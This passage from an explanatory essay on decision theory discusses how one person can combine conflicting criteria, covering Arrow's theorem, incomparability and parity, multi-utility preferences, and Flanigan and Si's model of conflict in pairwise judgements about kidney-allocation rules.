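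Muñoz does not recommend majority rule for values. He calls it "ridiculous" to insist that an option is better overall when it is better in two ways but vastly worse in a third. He takes Temkin's case about buying a fireplace more seriously. A medium fireplace seems worth its $800, and a better one seems worth another $300, but $1,100 seems too much to pay for any fireplace. This resembles Tversky's inner rule, since cost decides the choice only when the difference is large. Muñoz leaves open whether any inner rule that allows cycles is plausible. If none is, the ordering condition stands, but it needs a better defence than the claim that values stay fixed.

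The weak Pareto condition is easier to defend for one person's criteria than for a group's members. A group might have reasons, such as respect for rights, to overrule what all its members want. But the committee member's criteria are meant to include everything she judges by, so if they all favour one rule, she has no reason left to prefer another.

**Non-dictatorship.** A person can always follow one criterion and use the others only to break ties, but the others then count for very little. More commonly, people consider some criteria more important than others. Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, cites the philosopher Maarten Franssen's remark that criteria are rarely equally important, whereas voters normally count equally. Unequal importance does not avoid the theorem, because Arrow never assumed equal votes. Giving efficiency two votes out of four, for example,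 does not make it a dictator.

Giving up the independence condition allows the Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking. Suppose one criterion ranks four options A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. With four points for first place and one for last, B beats A by 11 to 10. If B falls to last place on the first criterion, A wins by 10 to 9, although every criterion still ranks A and B in the same order as before. According to Gaertner, some engineers defend an equivalent method for choosing between designs. But a person who reasons this way cannot say which of two rules she prefers until she knows the other options, and a pairwise question does not include them.

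Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain requires a method that works whatever people turn out to prefer. Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that this requirement makes no sense for moral criteria, because a criterion "cannot 'change its mind' about given alternatives". Voters can come to prefer a different candidate while the candidates stay the same. But if "younger, younger" yields 40 years of life and "older, older" yields 16, the second rule cannot rank higher by the criterion of years of life. A different ranking would require different rules or a different criterion. On this view, the committee member needs a method only for the rankings she has.

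Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, accept that this may work in some cases but argue that it is not a general solution. One of their three reasons is that we may not know how the options rank. For example, the committee member might have to choose an inner rule before anyone has worked out how many years of life each policy would yield. Another is that a policy is not defined by all its effects, so the same policy could have turned out fairer or less fair than it did.

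Their third reason is that theorists can prove similar impossibility results with the facts about the options held fixed. These proofs require enough variety among the options to replace the variety among rankings, and a verdict that depends only on how the options do on the criteria. The million or so rules for 20 kidneys may supply a lot of variety. But criteria can be linked, as equal treatment and inclusion are in the two-kidney example, so some combinations never arise.

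Hurley rejects the other requirement too. She describes a theory on which the best outcome has the most total welfare, unless someone would fall below a minimum, in which case equality matters more. The minimum seems to change the weights of the criteria without being a criterion itself. Hedden and Nebel reply that the number of people below the minimum may well be a criterion. They suspect that such apparent exceptions usually mean we have not yet found all the basic criteria.

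### Comparing criteria with each other

Arrow's framework also assumes that only rankings are available. Arrow thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen showed that knowing how strongly each person prefers one option to another does not avoid the impossibility unless we can also compare those strengths between people. Within one person, the equivalent is comparing a gain on one criterion with a loss on another. The weighing view uses weights to make this comparison, so it is one way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result.

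Hedden and Nebel think two criteria are harder to compare than two people's well-being, even when one person holds both criteria. Two people's well-being is at least the same kind of thing, whereas it seems nonsensical to ask whether someone's courage is greater than her honesty. The committee member's two criteria, years of life and equal treatment, differ just as much in kind.

Using grades requires a little less than using weights. Suppose the food charity's manager grades each rule for efficiency, equality and need, in that order. Rule 1 gets excellent, poor and acceptable, rule 2 gets good, excellent and poor, and rule 3 gets poor, acceptable and good. These grades match his three rankings. The middle grade is "good" for rule 2 and "acceptable" for the other two, so rule 2 wins and there is no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that ranking by the middle grade meets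 all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But the grades must mean the same thing throughout. If "good" is easier to earn on need than on efficiency, the manager learns little from the middle grade, and a result close to Arrow's applies again when the standards can differ freely.

### Criteria on different scales

The criteria may allow different kinds of measurement. We measure years of life on a ratio scale, on which 40 is twice as much as 20. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which we can compare differences but "twice as hot" means nothing. An ordinal scale gives only an order. For example, a doctor might be able to say which of two patients has the more urgent need, but not how much more urgent it is.

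Suppose the committee member adds years of life to a fairness score that is only ordinal. One rule yields 40 years and has a fairness score of 1, while another yields 35 years and has a score of 3, so the first wins by 41 to 38. But any numbers in the same order describe the fairness ranking equally well. If she changes the 3 to a 10, the second rule wins by 45 to 41, although neither rule has changed.

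A theorem based on the work of Anna Khmelnitskaya suggests that no better formula exists. It applies when criteria fall into at least two groups and criteria from different groups cannot be compared. The theorem keeps conditions like Arrow's and adds two more. The overall ranking must not be sensitive to arbitrarily small changes (continuity), and it must stay the same when we replace any group's numbers with others that carry the same information (invariance). The only inner rules that meet all these conditions let one group decide everything, and the other criteria do not even break ties. Hedden and Nebel point out that a criterion that never makes any difference is hardly a criterion.

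The theorem assumes that a criterion can take any value, including negative ones. If the committee member had only two criteria, both always positive and measured on ratio scales, she could multiply them. Switching from years to months would multiply every product by 12 and leave the ranking unchanged. Multiplying does not help with an ordinal criterion, because she could still reverse the ranking by renumbering that criterion.

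Giving up continuity would let the committee member put one criterion strictly first, but then the smallest gain on it would outweigh any loss on the others. Hedden and Nebel consider this too extreme for most purposes. They reject invariance instead, because it treats a change of units the same as a real change in outcomes. Suppose the figures for "younger, younger" and a mixed rule change from 40 and 28 to 80 and 56. Invariance requires her to rank the rules as she did before, whatever the reason for the change. That makes sense if someone has started counting in half-years. But if transplants now last twice as long, choosing the mixed rule would mean losing 24 years of life instead of 12, and she could reasonably accept the smaller loss for the sake of inclusion but not the larger one.

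Their solution replaces the bare numbers with the amounts those numbers represent. Forty years and 80 half-years are the same amount, so changing the units no longer counts as a change. Invariance then becomes a claim about real differences, such as longer-lasting transplants, and they see little reason to accept it in general. This also answers Arrow's theorem, because many inner rules become possible again without invariance. One such rule sets a reference amount for each criterion, measures every option against these amounts and adds up the results, which is close to the weighted total of the weighing view.

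Hedden and Nebel offer that sum only to show that such criteria can be combined. They do not defend it or any other inner rule as the right one. They also allow that, for some concepts, there may be no fact about which inner rule applies.

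## The view that some conflicts stay unresolved

The committee member may find no weights she endorses and no inner rule she trusts. On a third view, there may be no overall verdict for her to find. She can fully understand "younger, younger" and a mixed rule, yet neither prefer one nor consider them equally good. Her overall ranking is then incomplete, even though each of her criteria ranks all four rules.

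The philosopher Isaac Levi defended this view in *Hard Choices: Decision Making under Unresolved Conflict* (1986). He argued that a rational person who accepts several conflicting ways of valuing her options may have to choose before she has resolved the conflict, and so without judging that her option is best, all things considered. For Levi, an option is admissible only if it is best on at least one of the valuations she still accepts.

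According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen held that choosing an option is justified if no alternative is better, a standard he called maximization. This is weaker than requiring a best option, one at least as good as every alternative, which may not exist when a ranking has gaps. Sen applied his standard to the story of a donkey that starves between two haystacks. If the donkey cannot rank the haystacks, neither is best, but choosing either is justified and starving is not. For the committee member, Sen's standard excludes "older, older", which is worse than "younger, younger", and allows the other three rules if she cannot rank them.

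### The small-improvement test

A person who says "I can't choose" might just mean that the options are tied. Philosophers distinguish a tie from a gap, where neither option is better and they aren't equally good either, by imagining that one option is slightly improved. In an example from Joseph Raz, neither a successful career as a lawyer nor one as a clarinettist seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. Raz thought it wouldn't be, so the two careers were not tied.

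Suppose that better storage adds one month to the 28 years of life that a mixed rule yields. The test then has three premises:

- The committee member does not prefer either "younger, younger" or the original mixed rule to the other.
- She prefers the improved mixed rule to the original.
- She does not prefer the improved mixed rule to "younger, younger".

If the original mixed rule and "younger, younger" had been tied, anything better than one would have been better than the other. That was not the case, so they were not tied. Two patients who differ only in their initials, however, would be tied, because an extra month of life for one of them would be enough to decide between them.

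The argument is older than Raz's example. The statistician Leonard Savage hinted at a version for preferences in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958, which he credited to Howard Raiffa, later Keeney's co-author.

The test rules out an exact tie that the person recognises, but it leaves several other explanations open. The committee member may suspect that one rule is far better without knowing which, in which case a difference of a month may not settle her choice. She may also not have finished thinking. Thoma notes that Bradley treats preferences as incomplete when people have not made up their minds, for instance because of cognitive limits. More thought might then complete her preferences.

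A third explanation is vagueness. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else, and "better" may have borderline cases too. If so, it is neither true nor false that the mixed rule is better than "younger, younger". John Broome, the best-known defender of this explanation, argues that vagueness and genuine gaps cannot coexist, so we should give up the gaps. His argument relies on what he calls the collapsing principle, but other philosophers have offered many counterexamples to it. Some philosophers prefer vagueness even without that principle, because it explains the same cases and we already have to accept that it exists.

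### Options that are on a par

The small-improvement test shows that one option can be neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another, but the two may still be comparable. Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, argued for a fourth possibility, in which two comparable options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they differ too much in kind to be equally good. Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo.

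*The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) offers a chaining argument in support. It starts with a sculptor so bad that Mozart is clearly more creative, then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, ending with Michelangelo. Chang thinks that such a small difference in a single respect cannot make one sculptor incomparable with Mozart if the previous sculptor was comparable with him. Since Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor, he must be comparable with everyone in the series, including Michelangelo.

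The same argument could be made about kidneys. A mixed rule that yielded only one year of life would presumably be worse than "younger, younger", and we could add a month at a time until it yielded 28 years. But arguments of this form can fail when a term is vague. Adding one grain of sand never seems to turn a few grains into a heap, yet adding enough grains does. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "comparable with" is also vague, and that Chang's defence covers only one of the two ways vagueness could undermine the argument.

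Parity is also a claim about value, whereas internal pluralism is about a person. Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed that two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. On that account, if "younger, younger" and a mixed rule are on a par, one committee member could firmly prefer the first and another the second without either being mistaken or torn. Johan Gustafsson replies that if Chang's argument works for value, it should also work for preferences, so there would be a fourth attitude besides preferring, dispreferring and being indifferent.

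### Several utility functions at once

A single utility function cannot represent a gap, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. A set of functions can. With a multi-utility preference, a person regards *x* as at least as good as *y* only if every function in a set *U* gives *x* at least as high a number:

$$x \succsim y \iff u(x) \ge u(y) \text{ for every } u \in U$$

She strictly prefers *x* if at least one function also gives it a higher number. If one function gives *x* a higher number and another gives *y* a higher number, she does not rank them.

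Suppose the committee member finds both of the earlier sets of weights reasonable and cannot choose between them. One gives 0.5 to years of life, 0.2 to equal treatment and 0.3 to inclusion, while the other swaps the weights on years of life and inclusion. Each set gives her a utility function.

| Rule | Function with more weight on years of life | Function with more weight on inclusion |
|---|---|---|
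| younger, younger | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| mixed | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| mixed, with one more year of life | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| older, older | 0.20 | 0.20 |

She prefers every other rule to "older, older", because both functions rank it last. She also prefers the improved mixed rule to the original. But the functions rank "younger, younger" and the mixed rule in opposite orders, even with the extra year. The mixed rule would have to yield 7.2 more years before both functions ranked it at least as high as "younger, younger". So an analyst could measure the size of her gap.

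Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, showed that a model proposed by the philosopher Joshua Gert cannot be right. The model gives each option a range of numbers and counts one option as better than another only if its whole range is higher. Suppose "younger, younger" has a range of 0.50 to 0.70 and the mixed rule has a range of 0.55 to 0.65. The improved mixed rule has a range of 0.57 to 0.66, which overlaps with the original's, so Gert's model would not count even a free extra year as an improvement.

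Chang then considered a repaired model, in which one option is better than another if both ends of its range are at least as high and the ranges differ. Two options are on a par if one range lies strictly inside the other. This model gives the right results for the table, but Chang found a counterexample. Suppose apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in taste. Mixing any two of them might produce a cocktail that is better than either ingredient but not better than the third juice. The model rules this out. If the three juices are on a par, their ranges lie one inside another, so a cocktail that is better than the juices with the widest and narrowest ranges must also be better than the third.

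Three utility functions solve the problem, one each for apple, orange and pineapple juice. Each function gives 1 to drinks that contain its juice and 0 to all others. The apple and orange cocktail scores 1, 1 and 0, so it is better than apple juice (1, 0 and 0) and orange juice (0, 1 and 0). Pineapple juice scores 0, 0 and 1, so the functions rank it and the cocktail differently. Unlike a range, which keeps only the highest and lowest scores, a set of functions also shows which function gave each score.

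The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok extended the idea to lotteries in 2004. Let $p(z)$ be the chance that lottery *p* gives outcome *z*. A person regards *p* as at least as good as *q* exactly when every function in the set gives *p* at least as high an expected utility:

$$\sum_z p(z)\,u(z) \;\ge\; \sum_z q(z)\,u(z) \quad \text{for every } u \in U$$

*Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) shows that, with finitely many outcomes, such a set exists exactly when every lottery is at least as good as itself and the preferences satisfy transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in preference. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes how they compare.

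Someone with such preferences does not necessarily have one criterion for each function. Aryal (2025) notes in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory* that mathematicians can reconstruct any ranking of this kind, including its gaps, from the points on which a family of complete rankings agree. They could do this even for a person who had simply not thought about some of the options. Dubra and colleagues' model could also describe a person who is unsure about her future tastes.

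### When the outcome is uncertain

Requiring all the functions to agree has an odd consequence for lotteries. Suppose the committee member's two functions give a compromise rule 0.60 and 0.55. She has no ranking between the compromise and either "younger, younger" or the mixed rule. But a coin toss between those two has expected scores of 0.625 and 0.575. Both are higher than the compromise's scores, so she must prefer the coin toss, even though she prefers neither of its possible results to the compromise.

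*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options, independence is incompatible with negative dominance. Negative dominance is the principle that a person who prefers one lottery to another must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The paper treats this incompatibility as a reason to doubt the multi-utility approach, since its defenders have to give up negative dominance, which seems almost self-evident.

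Levi's and Sen's standards also differ on the compromise rule. Sen's allows her to choose it over the other two rules, because it is not worse than either. Levi's does not, because neither function ranks it first. Levi's standard therefore fits better with her preference for the coin toss.

The functions give a more attractive answer in a case from Caspar Hare. Suppose a coin toss will decide which rule the hospital adopts, and the committee member can choose between two lotteries. In one, heads means "younger, younger" and tails means the mixed rule, each with a small improvement. The other swaps the two rules and leaves out the improvements. However the coin lands, she has no preference between the results of the two lotteries. Yet both functions give the improved lottery a higher expected score, and Hare agrees that she should choose it.

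### Tallying each side separately

Flanigan and Si represent conflict differently, without requiring all the criteria to agree. Suppose a person must choose between patients A and B. Each criterion *j* has a weight $\omega_j$, and the weights sum to 1. Each criterion also produces a gap $\delta_j$ between −1 and 1, which is positive if the criterion favours A and negative if it favours B. We take these gaps as given, though it is not obvious how a criterion for judging whole rules can produce one for a single case.

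The model adds up the weighted evidence for each patient separately:

$$s^+ = \sum_j \omega_j \max(\delta_j, 0), \qquad s^- = \sum_j \omega_j \max(-\delta_j, 0)$$

The total, $r = s^+ + s^-$, measures how strongly she feels about the choice. The difference, $\kappa = s^+ - s^-$, measures how decisively the evidence favours A. Two thresholds, $\tau_r$ and $\tau_\kappa$, then determine which of four states she is in:

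- **Indifference:** the total *r* is below $\tau_r$.
- **Preference for A:** the total is high enough, and $\kappa$ is at least $\tau_\kappa r$.
- **Preference for B:** the total is high enough, and $-\kappa$ is at least $\tau_\kappa r$.
- **Conflict:** the total is high enough, but the difference is too small in either direction.

The difference has to reach a certain share of the total, so it must be larger when more is at stake. The table shows three cases with two criteria and both thresholds set to 0.25.

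| Weights | Gaps | Evidence for A | Evidence for B | Total | Difference | Difference needed | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and −1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | conflict |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 and −1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 | prefers A |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 and −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 | none, as the total is below 0.25 | indifference |

A random-utility model uses only the difference, so it treats the conflict and the indifference in this table as the same tie. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, she prefers A even though one criterion fully supports B. If each criterion were a separate function in a multi-utility preference, she would not rank A and B in that case.

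A small improvement does not resolve the conflict in the table. Suppose patient B improves a little on the criterion that favours A, so that the gap on that criterion shrinks from 1 to 0.9. The evidence is now 0.45 for A and 0.50 for B, a difference of 0.05, but she needs a difference of about 0.24 to prefer B. She does not prefer B until the gap has fallen to 0.6. With a threshold of 0.25, she prefers one patient only if the evidence for that patient is at least five-thirds of the evidence for the other.

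Flanigan and Si suggest that the same method could compare whole rules, though they deliberately do not define a person's overall preferences in the main model. With weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the committee member's evidence for "younger, younger" is 0.45, from years of life and equal treatment, and her evidence for the mixed rule is 0.30, from inclusion. The difference of 0.15 is less than the roughly 0.19 she needs for a preference, so she is in conflict. On the weighing view, the same weights gave her a preference, because 0.70 is more than 0.55. She still prefers both of these rules to "older, older".

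In this model, indifference also persists after small improvements, because it covers every case where the evidence is weak, not just exact ties. This can produce strange results. Suppose three patients have the following weighted scores on two criteria.

| Patient | Score on one criterion | Score on the other |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Between A and B, the evidence is 0.22 for A and 0.12 for B, which is enough for her to prefer A. Between B and C, it is 0.22 for B and 0.12 for C, so she prefers B. But between A and C the total is only 0.20, so she counts as indifferent in the model, although A is better than C on both criteria. This pattern violates transitivity. A low threshold for indifference makes such cases rarer, but whoever uses the model has to decide how much evidence is too little to matter.

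### People must act anyway

Economists have often defended the assumption that preferences are complete on the ground that "people, in the end, make choices", as *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) puts it. The kidney has to go to someone, and if the committee member votes for "younger, younger", an observer can record that she ranked it at least as high as the alternatives.

This works if "preference" just means a pattern of choices, but then we learn nothing about her judgement from completeness. The donkey that picks one haystack has not discovered that it is better. *Constructive Decision Theory* adds that we recognise indecisiveness in ourselves and others, so a theory meant to describe people's tastes should allow for it. We can leave indecisiveness out of a theory that describes only consistent choice. A hospital that asks people what they want its rules to do presumably cares about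 their judgement, because it intends to apply their answers to patients they have never considered.

A more serious worry is that a choice without a verdict may be arbitrary. Chang argued in the 1997 thesis that nobody can justify a choice between options that are truly incomparable. Parity therefore matters to Chang, because it would allow the committee member to justify choosing either rule. Under Sen's standard, she can justify either choice without parity, since neither rule is worse. Raz adds that she has good reasons for each option and acts on the reasons for whichever one she chooses. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that a choice between incomparable options can be justified, on grounds meant to be acceptable even to people who think that justification depends on comparison.

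These replies make it reasonable for her to choose, but her choice has no more authority than the evidence behind it. She could give a sound reason for voting for "younger, younger", but she could have given an equally sound one for voting for the mixed rule.

### A losing series of swaps

Gaps can also make a person worse off through a series of choices that each seem reasonable. Suppose the hospital currently uses the mixed rule with one extra year of life. The committee member has no preference between this and "younger, younger", so she agrees to switch. Later, someone proposes the mixed rule without the extra year. She has no preference between these two either, so she agrees again. The hospital now has a rule she considers worse than the one it started with. If she would give up a little to get the extra year back, the series could start again.

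Ties do not have this problem because, as Chang pointed out in 2005, a series of swaps between equally good options always ends with something as good as the starting point. But a gap is less dangerous than a cycle. The food charity's manager, whose preferences formed a cycle, wanted every swap enough to pay for it. The committee member didn't object to her swaps, but she didn't prefer them either, so she could have refused them.

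One way to refuse is to keep the current option unless she prefers the other one. The economist Truman Bewley proposed this inertia rule, which *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes as an alternative approach to incomplete preferences. With this rule, she would have kept the improved mixed rule from the start. The drawback is that her choice depends on the starting point. If the hospital had started with "younger, younger", she would have kept that instead.

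Broome's reply relies on the chooser remembering her earlier choice. When she chose "younger, younger" over the improved mixed rule, she also implicitly chose it over anything worse than the improved mixed rule, including the original mixed rule. She should therefore stick with "younger, younger". She may change her mind, but then she has to disown her earlier choice. According to Broome, ending up worse off in this way need not be irrational, but endorsing both choices at the same time would be puzzling.

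Hsieh and Chang explain why a past choice might matter. Hsieh argues that constantly switching between careers defeats the point of having one, because success takes commitment. Constantly changing the rule for allocating kidneys could also defeat the point of having one, since patients and doctors need to know which rule applies. Chang thinks that when the reasons we find in the world don't settle a choice, we can commit ourselves to an option and so create a new reason to stay with it.

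Any of these replies can protect the committee member, as long as she remembers what she chose or knows the current rule. They do not apply to a survey about unrelated pairs of imaginary patients, with no current option and no lasting commitment. She could choose one way in one question and the other way in the next without being irrational in either. The replies also make gaps harder to see from outside, because an observer who sees her always keep the current rule might conclude that she prefers it.

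### One scale for every criterion

Flanigan and Si's model leaves room for conflict, but it still measures all criteria on one weighted scale. Subtracting one rule's total from another's gives the same difference that the weighing view uses. The model only adds that this difference has to be large enough compared with the evidence on both sides. Flanigan and Si use the totals to measure regret, which is how far a rule's total falls short of the highest total. They do not claim that the person prefers the rule with the highest total.

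They acknowledge that the model treats all criteria as "commensurable objects of identical structure". Someone who believes in incommensurable values would reject this. Raz imagines a person offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Many people would find the offer insulting, partly, Raz thinks, because being a good companion involves seeing companionship and money as incommensurable. He does not mean that companionship is worth more than any sum, because then everyone who took the money would be acting against reason. In the model, by contrast, companionship and money would each have a weight, and a large enough gap in the evidence would settle the choice.

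The model can approximate a criterion that always takes priority by giving it nearly all the weight, for example 0.99. But this represents someone who refuses to trade that criterion off as someone who would accept a small loss on it for a large enough gain on the others. The approximation also works poorly for someone with two such criteria. If each has a weight of 0.495, a gap of 1 on one outweighs a gap of 0.5 on the other, even though she may regard both as inviolable.

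She could avoid a common scale by treating each criterion as a separate utility function and ranking one rule above another only when all the functions agree. But this would leave four of the six pairs of kidney rules unranked. She also couldn't judge a rule that adds thousands of years of life but makes one patient wait a day longer than another, though most people could. A set of acceptable weights, like the pair in the two-function example, would let her judge that rule and leave closer conflicts open. Using weights still assumes that enough extra years of life would make up for a loss of equal treatment, which a strict believer in incommensurable values denies.

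## Whether an answer about one case shows what someone wants of the whole rule

The committee member judges whole rules, but most surveys would ask her about one kidney at a time. If an interviewer asks only who should get the autumn kidney, her years-of-life criterion favours the younger patient, who would gain 12 more years than the older one, whoever got the spring kidney. She can't apply her other two criteria until she knows who got the spring kidney. If it went to a younger patient, treating like cases alike means choosing the younger patient again, while serving both age groups means choosing the older one. If it went to an older patient, both choices are reversed.

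Her honest answer might begin with "it depends", but a pairwise comparison doesn't allow that answer. She has to either assume something about the spring kidney or ignore two of her three criteria.

### The effect of changing one output

The background rule is what a decision rule does in every case except the one in question. If *F* is a rule, *x* is a case and *y* is a possible output, let $F_{x \to y}$ be the rule that gives *y* in case *x* and does the same as *F* everywhere else. Flanigan and Si then define the gap between two outputs, *y* and *y′*, by a criterion *j* as

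$$g_j(F) = u_j(F_{x \to y}) - u_j(F_{x \to y'})$$

where $u_j$ is the score of a whole rule on that criterion. This is how a criterion for judging whole rules can produce evidence about a single case. The table shows the committee member's gaps for the autumn kidney, with positive numbers favouring the younger patient.

| Who gets the spring kidney | Years of life | Like cases treated alike | Both age groups served |
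|---|---|---|---|
| younger | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| older | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Criteria differ in how much their gaps depend on the background:

- **Perfectly separable:** the gap is the same for every background rule.
- **Separable:** the size of the gap may vary, but it never changes direction.
- **Inseparable:** some background rules favour one output and others favour the other.
- **Perfectly inseparable:** the gap is $\delta$ for exactly half of the background rules and $-\delta$ for the other half.

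Years of life is perfectly separable here, and the other two criteria are perfectly inseparable. Years of life would be separable, but not perfectly, if each extra year counted for less than the last. For example, if the score were the square root of the total years, choosing the younger patient in autumn would add 1.29 to the score if the older patient had been chosen in spring, but only 1.03 if the younger one had.

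### Three fairness criteria

Flanigan and Si give formulas for three common fairness criteria. Egalitarianism judges a rule by how well the worst-off recipient does in the long run:

$$u_{\text{egal}}(F) = 2 \min_i \, \mathbb{E}_x\big[v_i(x, F(x))\big]$$

Here $v_i(x, F(x))$ is how much recipient *i* benefits from the rule's output in case *x*, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over cases, weighted by how often they occur. The 2 only makes the numbers more convenient.

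Proportionality sets a target share $\alpha_\ell$ for each group $\ell$ and penalises departures from it. If $s_\ell(F)$ is the share of cases in which the rule gives the good to a member of the group, then

$$u_{\text{prop}}(F) = -\sum_\ell \big(s_\ell(F) - \alpha_\ell\big)^2$$

Equal treatment uses a list of matched cases, which differ only in a protected feature such as a patient's gender. For each pair of cases, *x* and *x′*, a function $\eta$ specifies which output in *x′* corresponds to which output in *x*. The score is the fraction of pairs in which the rule does the corresponding thing:

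$$u_{\text{eq}}(F) = \frac{\text{number of matched pairs with } F(x') = \eta(F(x))}{\text{number of matched pairs}}$$

All three formulas compare outputs across cases, so which output they favour in one case can depend on the outputs in the others. Flanigan and Si prove this for egalitarianism in a setting with at least three recipients, where every pair competes for every good and nobody benefits without receiving one. For any two recipients, suppose the background rule gives the first nothing and everyone else something. The first then ends up with nothing unless they get the good in question, so egalitarianism favours them. If the background rule leaves out the second recipient instead, egalitarianism favours the second.

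### When local answers are enough

The random-utility models that researchers fit to pairwise answers give each output in each case a single score, $V(x, y)$. Flanigan and Si prove that these models are exactly the special case of their model in which every criterion is perfectly separable and the thresholds for indifference and conflict are both zero. The two kinds of model then predict the same answers and lead to the same recommended rules.

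The proof works in both directions. Suppose we start with a random-utility model. We can turn its scores into a single criterion that judges a rule by its total score over all cases:

$$u_V(F) = \sum_x V(x, F(x))$$

Changing the output in one case changes only one term of the sum. The gap is therefore $V(x, y) - V(x, y')$ whatever the background, so the criterion is perfectly separable. With both thresholds at zero, the probability of each answer depends only on this gap, as in the random-utility model.

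Now suppose we start with several perfectly separable criteria. We pick any background rule $F^0$ and give each output the score

$$V(x, y) = \sum_j \omega_j \, u_j(F^0_{x \to y})$$

where $\omega_j$ is the weight on criterion *j*. The difference between two scores is then the weighted sum of the criteria's gaps, and it would have been the same if we had picked another background rule.

If every criterion is perfectly separable, both models also recommend the same rules. We can change one rule into another one case at a time, and each change adds the same amount whatever we changed before it, so the total effect is the sum of the separate effects. For example, the rule "older, older" yields 16 years of life. Giving the spring kidney to the younger patient adds 12 years and so does giving them the autumn kidney, so both changes together add 24. Equal treatment isn't separable. Either change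 alone lowers its score from 1 to 0, so adding up the effects predicts a fall of 2, but making both changes leaves the score at 1.

When its conditions hold, the theorem supports using local questions. It also implies that a person with ten perfectly separable criteria and no indecision answers exactly like someone with one criterion. Pairwise answers would then be enough to find the rule with the highest total, but they wouldn't show whether the person was an internal pluralist.

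### How equality disappears

When a gap depends on the background, a person still has to give one answer. Flanigan and Si assume that, for each criterion, she combines the gaps for all possible background rules into one number, for example by averaging them. They allow other methods if the result depends only on the gaps, not on which background produced each one. If all the gaps are equal, the result must equal that shared value.

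For the committee member, averaging gives 0.5 for years of life and 0 for each of the other two criteria. Suppose her weights on years of life, equal treatment and inclusion are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Her net evidence is then 0.15 in favour of the younger patient, and the same for the spring kidney. Inclusion has half of her weight but no effect on her answers. An analyst who takes these answers at face value will recommend "younger, younger", which totals 0.50, although either mixed rule totals 0.65.

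Flanigan and Si describe a more extreme case. A rule must assign each of two goods to one of two recipients, here called Ana and Ben, who would benefit equally from either good. The person judging the rules, a relative of Ana's, puts a weight of $1 - e$ on egalitarianism and $e$ on favouring her family, where $e$ is less than a half.

| Who gets the first good, then the second | Egalitarianism | Family | Weighted total |
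|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ana | 0 | 1 | $e$ |
| Ana, Ben | 1 | 0.5 | $1 - e/2$ |
| Ben, Ana | 1 | 0.5 | $1 - e/2$ |
| Ben, Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we ask her who should get the first good. Egalitarianism favours Ana by 1 if Ben gets the second good and Ben by 1 if Ana gets it, which averages to 0. The family criterion favours Ana by 0.5 either way, so the net evidence is 0.5*e* for Ana. The same holds for the second good.

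A learner that assumes perfectly separable criteria can fit these answers perfectly with the family criterion alone, and so it recommends giving both goods to Ana. The regret of that rule is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{e}{2}\right) - e = 1 - \tfrac{3e}{2}$$

The worst rule gives both goods to Ben and has a total of 0, so its regret is $1 - e/2$. The paper's main text gives this regret as $1 - e$, but the calculation in its appendix agrees with the table. If *e* is 0.1, the learned rule has a regret of 0.85 and the worst rule has 0.95. As she cares more about equality, *e* shrinks and both figures approach 1, so the recommended rule becomes nearly as bad for her as the worst one.

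Asking more questions of the same kind would not determine her weight on equality. Suppose that weight is 0.9, and we multiply her net evidence of 0.05 by a noise factor of 100 before using the Bradley-Terry formula. She then chooses Ana 99.3 percent of the time. Someone who cares only about family has net evidence of 0.5, and with a noise factor of 10 chooses Ana equally often. For any weight on equality from 0 up to, but not including, 1, some noise factor gives the same result. Only someone who puts no weight on family would answer differently, by splitting her choices evenly.

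In the general proof, half the gaps for a perfectly inseparable criterion are $\delta$ and half are $-\delta$. Reversing a question changes the sign of every gap, so the reversed list contains the same numbers as the original. Any method that ignores which background produced which gap therefore assigns equal evidence to both outputs, and the criterion drops out of the difference between them. Removing the criterion from the model rescales the others by a common factor, which looks the same as a change in noise.

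The result therefore depends on the analyst not knowing how noisy the person's answers are. In the example, an analyst who knew the person's noise factor could work out her weight on family from how often she chose Ana, and the rest would be her weight on equality. But from local answers alone, the analyst can learn only the product of the noise factor and the weight.

For equal treatment, exact half-and-half splits are not rare even in problems with more than two cases. If each case has two possible outputs and one matching case, half of all background rules favour each output, however many cases there are. Egalitarianism often has gaps of several sizes in larger problems, so it no longer fits the definition of perfect inseparability, but the proof only requires the gaps to be symmetrical around zero. If two recipients would benefit equally and face the same competition, every background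 that favours one has a mirror image that favours the other by the same amount, so the evidence still cancels out.

### How proportionality turns into favouritism

When the gaps are not symmetrical, an inseparable criterion does affect the answers, but an analyst can mistake it for another criterion. Suppose someone judges the rules for Ana and Ben only by proportionality, with target shares of 0.6 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben. If *p* is Ana's actual share, the formula simplifies to $-2(p - 0.6)^2$. Giving each person one good scores −0.02, giving both goods to Ana scores −0.32, and giving both to Ben scores −0.72.

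We again ask who should get the first good:

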